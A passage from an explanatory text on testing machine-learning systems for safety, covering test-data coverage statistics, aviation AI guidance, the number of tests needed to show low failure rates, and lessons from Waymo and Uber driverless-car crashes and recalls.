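The data fail if the total is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the total grows with the amount of data. Suppose half of all flights should have an intruder above and half below, and the actual split in the data is 50.5% to 49.5%. With 1,000 flights, χ² is 0.1, far below the usual limit of 3.84 for two bins. With a million flights and the same split, χ² is 100 and the data fail, although the difference of half a percentage point has no practical importance.

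The blur requirement for the flower app had the opposite problem: a model could pass it because there were too few pictures. In both cases, a significance test checks whether a difference exists, but the tester needs to know whether it is big enough to matter. The chi-squared test also assumes independent observations, and successive rows from one flight are not independent. In the collision-avoidance data, the time until the closest point was spread almost perfectly evenly, as it should have been, but it failed the test however many bins the team used.

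The team therefore turned to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the size of the mismatch and doesn't grow just because there are more data:

D = Σ P × log(P ÷ Q)

P is the share that a bin should have, and Q is the share it has in the data. D is zero when the two distributions match. Because each term is multiplied by P, D is larger when the data lack something common than when they have too much of something rare. Suppose fog should make up 10% of the sign reader's test images but makes up only 1%. With natural logarithms, D is 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.99) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.01), or about 0.14. If fog should make up 1% but makes up 10%, D is about 0.07.

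Stefani and colleagues suggest calling a result below 0.05 excellent, one from 0.05 to 0.15 good, and one of 0.5 or more a failure. They stress that these limits are their own, not regulatory. The limits need care because, in the fog example, a test set with a tenth of the expected fog would still count as good.

If a bin is empty, Q is zero and the divergence is infinite, so the team replaces the zero with a share of one in a million. A sign-reader test set with no fog would then have a divergence of about 1.06. With a replacement value of one in a thousand, it would be 0.37, so anyone who reports a divergence also has to report the replacement value.

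Here are some of the results for the vertical system and for a related one that gives left and right turns:

| Input | Bins with data | Divergence from the target | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the closest point (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 | excellent |
| Relative altitude (vertical system) | 89.65% | 1.04 | fail |
| Own vertical speed (vertical system) | 64.35% | 1.55 | fail |
| Range to the other aircraft (horizontal system) | 100% | 0.02 | excellent |
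| Relative heading (horizontal system) | 95.29% | 1.16 | fail |

The altitude data reach nearly nine in ten bins but still fail, because most rows lie within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target distribution spreads over 2,800 feet in either direction. They fail partly because of the target, a broad bell curve that the team chose on expert judgment. The team concedes that realistic encounters cluster at small altitude differences. If the target had been based on records of real traffic, the same data might have passed.

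The method also compares each input separately, so it can miss gaps in the combinations. A sign-reader test set could have the right share of fog and the right share of dusk but no image with both. The vertical system's inputs each filled between 64% and 100% of their bins, but in the team's other study, which used somewhat different ranges, the recordings covered only 3.36% of the combinations, counted before any rules removed some of those combinations.

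Stefani and colleagues recommend checking representativeness, then completeness, and adding data whenever either falls short. But adding scenarios to fill rare combinations also changes the proportions, so the test set may no longer be representative. If a combination occurs once in 10,000 flights, a representative set needs a million flights to include it 100 times. It is simpler to keep two test sets, one that covers every combination and one that matches real use, and to report their results separately.

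### What aviation regulators ask for

Under objective DM-08 of EASA's 2024 concept paper, developers should verify that the test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". The paper doesn't give a number for that level.

Another objective, LM-16, sets out when testing of a trained model is complete. Developers should confirm that their requirements-based test procedures and results are correct, explain any discrepancies, and show that they have verified every requirement. They should also evaluate the model's performance with "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" and check its stability under small input changes across the whole ODD.

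The wording about pairs is ambiguous. For ten conditions with four values each, it could mean the 45 pairs of conditions or the 720 pairs of values, both far fewer than the number of possible combinations. After simplification, VerticalCAS has three inputs, whose bins form 192,000 combinations but only 11,120 pairs, which 6,000 well-chosen test points could cover.

Stefani and colleagues read EASA's concept paper as requiring exhaustive coverage. DM-08 partly supports this reading because it refers to the whole ODD, but for performance LM-16 requires only pairs to be covered, as the companion paper notes. A developer who covered every pair could reasonably argue that they had met this part of LM-16. Because little is known about interactions inside neural networks, testing every combination is the safer standard wherever it is feasible.

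None of this is binding yet, because the 2024 paper is guidance, with methods that EASA expects to accept. According to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's rule-making project, the new rules will build on that version of the paper, so the wording of LM-16 may matter. EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

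The third issue of the concept paper, proposed on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, systems built on explicit logical rules, and operations in which no human may be present. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

Industry is writing its own standard in parallel, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is meant to cover the development and assurance of aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, which DO-178C was not designed for. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group's web page, lists ED-324 as a draft targeted for publication on 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so even if the standard is published on time, developers will have to wait for much of the guidance on applying it.

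### A region visited once

Whatever developers count, coverage shows only which combinations the system has met. The VerticalCAS study counts a combination as covered once one recorded moment falls inside it, regardless of the advice the network gave, so the coverage would have been the same even if every flight had ended in a near collision.

Stefani and colleagues explain this limit with an older model of how tests reveal faults in ordinary software. A test has to run the faulty part of the program, the fault has to corrupt the program's internal state, and the corruption has to reach a visible output. Covering a region of the ODD achieves only the first step.

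A network that answers correctly at one point in a region may still be wrong elsewhere in it. One VerticalCAS combination spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second of time, and the network may give different advice at two points inside it. A network's internal representation can also place similar inputs far apart and very different inputs close together, so tests spaced evenly across the ODD don't necessarily exercise the network evenly. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They suggest then inserting deliberate faults to see whether the scenarios in each region reveal them.

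## How many tests does it take to show acceptable performance?

One correct answer in a region proves little, so a tester must run many tests to support a claim about the failure rate. The number needed is easiest to calculate when every test passes.

### When nothing fails

Suppose a requirement allows fewer than one failure in 1,000. If a model's true failure rate is p, it passes each independent test with probability 1 − p, and it passes all of n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that an unacceptable model has at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

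(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this comes to 2,995 tests. The logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is approximately 3 ÷ p. This gives 300 tests for a rate of 1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

Testers call this 95% confidence. It isn't the probability that the model is good enough, which also depends on how common bad models were to begin with.

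The tester can decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, but the trial then needs about 4,740 tests, or about 6,300 for two failures. These longer trials are often worthwhile, because a trial that allows no failures rejects many good models. A model that fails once in 2,000 uses, half the rate the requirement allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If all 200 answers about the feverish baby were correct, the formula would give an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate. But those answers came from 20 messages, each run ten times. If the model treats a given message the same way on every run, the 200 answers count as only 20 tests, and the limit is 14%.

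### Harms too rare to test for

The number of tests needed, 3/p, is enormous when p is tiny. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

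Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is no higher than one in a billion would take three times as long, without any failures.

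Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system makes decisions infrequently. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the first failure would be expected after 1.32 years of testing. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Somebody also has to check whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

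*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

For cars, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, took American crash rates from 2013 and calculated the necessary mileage:

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
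|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The third column is the clean-record formula with miles in place of tests. The last column allows for failures, and comes from:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − λ))²

Here h is the human rate and λ is the automated car's rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so a small advantage takes far more miles to prove than a large one. Showing that a car causes 5% fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles.

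A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones called a similar figure silly. That figure was for the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the death rate to within 20%, which 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether test driving can provide enough evidence to justify putting the cars on the road at all. A fleet of 100,000 can provide that evidence only after release, when the public has already been exposed to the risk.

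### Why a pass rate is not a failure rate in use

Expert scenarios reach dangerous situations much sooner than ordinary driving does, but their pass rate depends on how many of each kind the experts included. To get a failure rate in use, the tester also needs the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs. Here is an invented example:

| Conditions | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures per million uses |
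|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.01% | 98 |
| Hard | 1.9% | 1% | 190 |
| Corner cases | 0.1% | 30% | 300 |
| **All use** | **100%** | **0.059%** | **588** |

Corner cases make up a thousandth of use and cause half the failures. A tester who runs the same number of tests in each class will see about 10% of them fail, roughly 176 times the rate in use. A random sample of use would give the right rate on average, but 2,995 random tests would include only about three corner cases, so the developers would learn almost nothing about the largest source of failures. It is better to measure each class separately and then combine the results:

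failure rate in use = sum of (share of use × failure rate) over all classes

This calculation depends on accurate shares. Suppose the 0.1% comes from 10 corner cases in 10,000 recorded situations. The 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the failure rate in use could be anywhere from 0.043% to 0.084%. If the requirement is 0.07%, the tester can't tell whether the model meets it. Running more corner-case tests won't help, because the uncertainty is in how often those cases occur. The tester should either collect more recordings or use the top of the interval and accept that some models that meet the requirement will fail.

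The shares also change from place to place. Waymo found that crowds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco than in the Phoenix suburbs. If corner cases rose from 0.1% to 1% of use in a new city, the model in the table would fail 0.33% of the time, more than five times as often, without changing. A tester can recalculate the overall failure rate with the new shares, but only if the rate within each class stays the same, and a new city may have different corner cases. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another, even for ordinary software.

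### Oversampling the dangerous situations

Importance sampling does the same weighting for individual situations instead of broad classes. The tester deliberately chooses dangerous situations too often, then corrects for it:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum of fᵢ × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

In this formula, fᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it passes, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the situation in test i occurs in use, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the tester chooses it. If the tester is 1,000 times more likely to choose a situation than it is to occur in use, a failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as every situation that can cause a failure has some chance of being chosen.

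An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in a single set of tests. Suppose we run 1,000 tests in each of the three classes above. A corner-case failure has a weight of 0.003, a hard one 0.057, and an ordinary one 2.94. The expected 300 corner-case failures and 10 hard ones give an estimate of 0.049%. Most likely none of the 1,000 ordinary tests fails, but if one does, its weight triples the estimate to 0.147%.

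The remedy is to move tests back into ordinary conditions. The best split puts about four-fifths of all tests there and reaches a given precision with about a quarter as many tests as random sampling. This reduction is modest, and a much larger one is possible only if the tester can predict which particular moments are dangerous.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to do this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. In their simulated traffic, the other vehicles normally behave like those in recordings of human drivers. At critical moments the network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and the weights correct for this. The team removed uneventful driving from the network's training because it contains little information about crashes. They also tested a real automated car on test tracks with simulated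 vehicles around it. They reported that their method evaluated cars between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. If the highest figure applied to deaths, 11 billion miles would fall to 110,000.

The speed-up is measured against ordinary driving in the same simulated traffic, and the method doesn't make that simulation more accurate. The probabilities p(xᵢ) come from a model of how people drive. If that model makes a dangerous cut-in ten times rarer than it is on real roads, crashes from such cut-ins will count for a tenth of what they should. The method also concentrates on dangerous behaviour by other vehicles, so it doesn't speed up the search for faults such as braking for no reason on a quiet road.

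### Counting what was known beforehand

The calculations so far use only the test results. Bayesian methods also use the evidence that every car company has from earlier simulations, reviews and scenario tests. Before the trial, the engineers use this evidence to state how likely they consider each possible failure rate. This is called the prior, and they update it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing:

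chance of no failure in the next t hours = ((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

The numbers *a* and *b* describe the prior, roughly as if the engineers had already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. For engineers who start with no information, Littlewood and Strigini use *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. With this prior, after 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure is one half.

Suppose the engineers want even odds that the system will run for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. With a = 1, they need b to be 999,000. Before the test begins, a prior with that value already gives even odds that the system will run for 999,000 hours. The test adds only 0.1% of the million hours, and the rest comes from the engineers' prior belief.

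A shorter claim can benefit much more. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a model fails once in 100,000 uses, but think there is a 10% chance that something went wrong and it fails once in 1,000. After 2,995 clean tests, the probability of the higher failure rate drops from 10% to 0.6%. If the higher rate were 1 in 10,000, the same tests would reduce its probability only to 7.8%. The trial is good at ruling out large defects but provides very little evidence against small ones, so the engineers have to justify the prior probability of small defects in some other way.

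A record of successful earlier products is a weak justification. If a development method has met its target n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a measure of similarity for software. Strigini compares the problem to certifying a new type of airliner. Most types have turned out to be very safe, but the regulator has to decide whether the new one is among the few that kill many people before engineers fix the design.

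The prior must also come from separate evidence. If engineers use the same scenario tests to set the prior and to update it, they will be overconfident.

### Choosing the threshold

Whichever method the tester uses, someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. For driving, the usual candidate is the average human driver's rate, because crash statistics already exist. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines* that this average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car can beat it and still drive worse than an attentive person. The average also changes over time. According to Kalra and Paddock, American traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved.

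There is a case for a low threshold. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state highway safety offices, complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record. A RAND study modelled cars only slightly safer than human drivers and found that releasing them early could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. Strigini notes that early release raises an ethical problem, because today's road users would bear risks for the benefit of future ones.

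The UN rules set a higher standard, that of a competent and careful driver. Testers can apply it to scenarios but not easily to crash statistics, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo gives this as a reason for comparing its cars with all drivers.

A fixed limit, such as one failure in 1,000, is easy to test against, but the harm it permits grows with use. A chatbot that handles a million medical conversations a day could meet that limit and still give almost 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

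All three thresholds apply to totals, so good results for most people can hide bad results for a few. Setting a minimum standard for each group or condition prevents this but requires more tests. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 separately for 20 groups takes 59,900 tests without a failure. Good models will also fail this requirement by chance. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses in every group has only a 0.25% chance of completing the tests for all 20 without a failure, so the tester needs larger trials that allow a few failures.

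A sensible rule for a car would limit total harm and set a minimum level of safety for each type of road user. Pedestrians and cyclists don't benefit from safer motorway driving, and they never agreed to take part.

### What a driverless fleet's crash record shows

The largest published comparison comes from Waymo itself. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are crashes per million miles:

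| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes of each type, about 3, 80 and 183. They are somewhat too narrow because they ignore uncertainty in the human rate. Waymo's mileage nearly equals Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths, and it would show only that the death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too little to compare deaths separately.

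Teoh and colleagues provide a more independent check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), although they too rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. They studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, which human drivers rarely do, so the researchers read every crash description and counted only crashes where they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

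Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. It had three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether its rate was higher or lower than the human one. The estimate was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Showing that Waymo met a minimum standard for each type of road user would have required more miles than it had driven by then. Waymo's later, larger dataset has nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

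The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human baseline. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. The IIHS study makes neither adjustment and covers the whole urban area. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable in principle, since drivers crash more on crowded streets. Waymo does better than human drivers on injuries with either baseline, but the fivefold difference between the baselines is a good reason to trust the direction of the result more than the exact percentage.

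*Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode with an automated-vehicle safety engineer, raises further objections, including that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are aboard to get hurt. Teoh and colleagues confirm that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is convincing evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the difference.

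Other objections are harder to answer. Remote staff help the cars in unusual situations, so the record reflects both the cars and the staff. Cars that stop or brake unexpectedly can create risks for others. Good results in current cities don't guarantee good results in new ones, and Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and includes almost no snow. Yarin and Anand (2026) add in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger without any collision.

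### What survives retraining

Koopman also objects that the software keeps changing. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many releases, which the company pools because each has too few miles for a separate comparison. The result describes the average of past versions, weighted towards recent ones. Waymo relies on its release tests to show that the next version is safe.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that even in ordinary software, a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault might be than the one it replaced. The only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. An engineer repairing ordinary code can at least see which lines changed, whereas retraining a network can change every weight.

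Engineers once hoped to avoid starting again by fitting a curve to the times between failures and extrapolating it past the latest repair. These reliability growth models work for modest targets, but the returns diminish quickly because common faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated time to the next failure grew 3.6 times, while the total testing time grew almost 12 times. The models also usually assume that each repair removes one fault and adds none, which poorly describes what happens when a network is retrained.

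If a model fails on test 2,000 of 2,995 and the developers retrain it, the count of passed tests goes back to zero. The requirements, the scenarios, the operational profile and the checks on the simulator remain useful because they don't depend on the model's weights. The old test results can inform a Bayesian prior for the new model, but someone has to justify how much weight to give them.

Comparing a new model directly with the old one can save some of the work. The tester runs both on the same inputs, drawn at random from real use, and counts how often their outputs differ, which doesn't require correct labels. The new model's failure rate can exceed the old one's by at most the share of inputs on which they differ. If 2,995 inputs produce no difference, the failure rate has risen by less than 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This is useful for a model with a target failure rate of 1%.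 For a car whose fatal failures must be rarer than one in 100 million miles, the comparison takes as long as the original trial.

### Tests that developers have already used

Once developers have used a scenario suite to find and fix failures, a perfect score on it is weak evidence. Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 scenarios, and the developers retrain it until it passes them all. If retraining taught the model only those 50 scenarios, it will still fail about 5% of new ones, even though the clean-record formula would put its failure rate below 0.3%. The formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that the tests had no influence on the model.

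The same thing can happen without any training on the suite. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and runs all of them on the same 299 tests. Any one version has a 5% chance of passing every test, which is the risk the tester accepted, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 64%. If the team releases that version and reports only its score, the claim of 95% confidence is false.

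The old scenarios are still useful for catching faults that return. To decide whether to release the model, developers need a second set that nobody has used for development. Each use of this set makes it less independent, but an outside tester can slow this loss by reporting only whether the model passed and withholding the individual results.

Requirements-based testing makes it easier to replace a test set that has already been used. A held-out test set comes from recordings, and collecting a new one can take months. With a written precondition, testers can generate new images or concrete scenarios for every release and keep the same pass criterion. The new tests must still differ from the old ones in more than small details, or a model that has learned the old tests will pass the new ones too.

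## What can be done about conditions nobody foresaw?

A team can write new tests for every release and still test only the situations that somebody thought of. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. The sensors and computers all work as designed, but the design can't cope with the situation. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous. Here are some invented examples:

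| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | A pedestrian uses a crosswalk, and the car stops. | A carnival float stands at the kerb, and the car passes it safely. |
| **Hazardous** | The car misses children in dense fog. | The car misses a person carrying a mattress. |

Developers have to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing against written requirements mainly reduces the known ones. If a model fails a requirement about children in fog, the developers retrain it or keep the car out of fog, and the scenario is no longer hazardous. A hazard nobody foresaw, such as a mattress on the road, has no requirement to test against. A test may still expose an unknown hazard by luck, and a fix may also remove hazards nobody has found, but passing every requirement does not show how many hazards the requirements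 miss.

"Unknown" here means unknown to the development team. Other people may know the situation well, as three incidents with driverless cars show.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators quoted by Fortune (2019) found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the design more precisely.

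The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and its class. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it predicted that objects classified as "other" would stay where they were. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The software discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's class changed.

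The car's driving system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then repeatedly switched her classification between "vehicle", "other" and, later, "bicycle". After each switch it had no record of her movement, so it predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits. A correct prediction a second later would still have left enough room to stop.

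The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber feared false alarms, so it had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in such cases and rely on the human operator. The operator was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

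A traffic engineer could have identified this case after visiting the site. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other. Brickwork on the median looked like a path, and there were four signs against crossing, which cities seldom put up where nobody crosses. The engineer would not have known that the system erased an object's history when it reclassified the object, but didn't need to. A requirement to yield to people wherever they cross, tested with someone pushing a bicycle, would have had a good chance of exposing the fault.

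### A school bus that stays where it is

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a conflict between two rules. Waymo had designed its cars to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a bus then classified themselves as blocking it, and drove past to get out of its way.

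Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this fault. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped took priority.

Any American driving instructor could have named the situation. Asking what a car will do if the bus keeps loading for a minute takes more thought, but a school-bus driver might well have suggested it. The team would also have had to repeat that test on every release, because the rule about priority vehicles had caused no such trouble until the prediction software changed.

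The update did not end the violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry into the recall in November 2026 because most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

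### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it into a creek. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* says this happened because the car had no condition that would have forced it to stop for water.

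This gap was the easiest of the three to foresee, since the US weather service has long told drivers to turn around at flooded roads. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected water.

All three cases look more obvious in hindsight than they were. An expert asked in advance might have listed a thousand situations, with these three somewhere among them. Still, people outside the development teams could have described each situation, and the teams had missed how their own system would behave in it. Asking bus drivers, flood rescuers and wheelchair users what they see on the road costs little compared with a recall, but a team can't learn from their answers how much is still missing from the list.

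### Estimating what is still unseen

A team can estimate that from a log of real events, using a rule that the statisticians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of events logged

Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 unusual events and sorts them into kinds. Some kinds, such as double-parked lorries, appear hundreds of times, but 120 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is then about 120 ÷ 10,000, or 1.2%.

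Of the 10,000 events in the log, 120 are of a kind that appears only once. If we removed one event at random, there would be a 1.2% chance that its kind did not appear among the other 9,999. The next real event has about the same chance of being of a kind that is not in the log.

The estimate assumes that the events are independent and that the world stays the same. A new city or season violates the second assumption. Cars in one fleet easily violate the first, because they meet the same obstacle on the same day. On 19 April 2026, for example, Waymo recorded five events in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. If this kind of event had been new to the log, it would have gone from zero entries to five without ever counting as a kind seen once, so the estimate would have been too low. Counting each obstacle once per day would reduce this error.

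The estimate also depends on what the team counts as a kind. If the team logs every animal on the road as "animal", few kinds will have a single entry. If it logs deer, dogs and emus separately, more kinds will, and the estimated chance of a surprise will rise even though nothing on the road has changed. The team should therefore base its categories on differences that could affect the system's performance, and settle them before counting the entries.

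Even a sound estimate doesn't measure severity, because the formula counts a runaway balloon and a child in a cardboard costume as one kind each. The unseen 1.2% could be entirely harmless or could include the deadliest situation the car will ever encounter. A team can run the same calculation on dangerous events alone, but the estimate will be rougher because it will be based on far fewer entries.

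### Why fixing surprises one by one may not be enough

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who questioned Waymo's crash comparisons, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that developers may never reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing each one. The outcome depends on how the surprises are distributed. Here are two invented fleets that both start with one dangerous surprise per million miles:

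| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | once in 100 million miles | once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in the first billion miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds discovered | 100 | about 995 |
| Rate after fixing every discovered kind | almost zero | 99% of the original rate |

The developers of the second fleet work just as hard and make ten times as many repairs, but gain almost nothing. They could learn this early from the Good–Turing rule, since about 990 of their 1,000 surprises would be of kinds seen only once.

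A good repair can cover more than one kind of condition. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object. That should help with anything the software has trouble classifying, including a person with a shopping trolley or a mattress. Suppose the 100,000 kinds in the table fall into 1,000 families of 100, and each repair fixes a whole family. The first billion miles would then reveal about 63% of the families, and the rate would fall by about 63% instead of 1%.

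Recent recalls show that developers don't always manage such general repairs. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The wrong priority is the same type of mistake as with the school buses, but the earlier repair dealt only with buses. A team that took each such incident as a sign of badly ranked rules would check every pair of rules that can conflict.

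Another reply is that Waymo's cars have met many unforeseen conditions and still have far fewer injury crashes than Waymo estimates for human drivers. Rare conditions evidently don't cause enough injuries to keep a fleet worse than people at avoiding them. The evidence is weaker for deaths, where rare conditions matter most.

Koopman argues that driverless cars must also recognise when they meet something unforeseen and stay safe without understanding it. That moves part of the work of handling surprises from the test team to the running system, and engineers have already run into limits with each way of doing this.

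### Keeping the system out of trouble

The quickest remedy is to narrow the operational design domain (ODD). On the day its car went into the creek, Waymo stopped driving at times and places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. This restriction required no new software for recognising water, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall.

A month later, on 20 May, an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. The Next Web explains that the water rose before the weather service issued any warning, and that Waymo's restrictions relied partly on official alerts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that one car needed recovery and that Waymo then suspended service in several cities.

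A narrower ODD protects people only if there is a way to detect when the system is about to leave it. This is easy for a speed limit or a mapped area, but detecting a flash flood takes a sensor or a forecast, which can fail. Some conditions are also impossible to exclude. Uber barred its test cars from driving in heavy rain and snow, but pedestrians could still cross the road in front of them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

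A second program, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector, can raise an alarm when an input looks too unlike the training data. SMIRK's results show why the alarm needs a safe response. The detector correctly flagged the construction worker as unfamiliar, but the braking system did not brake for rejected images. Although this was the right response to a pyramid, it also meant that the system failed to brake for the worker.

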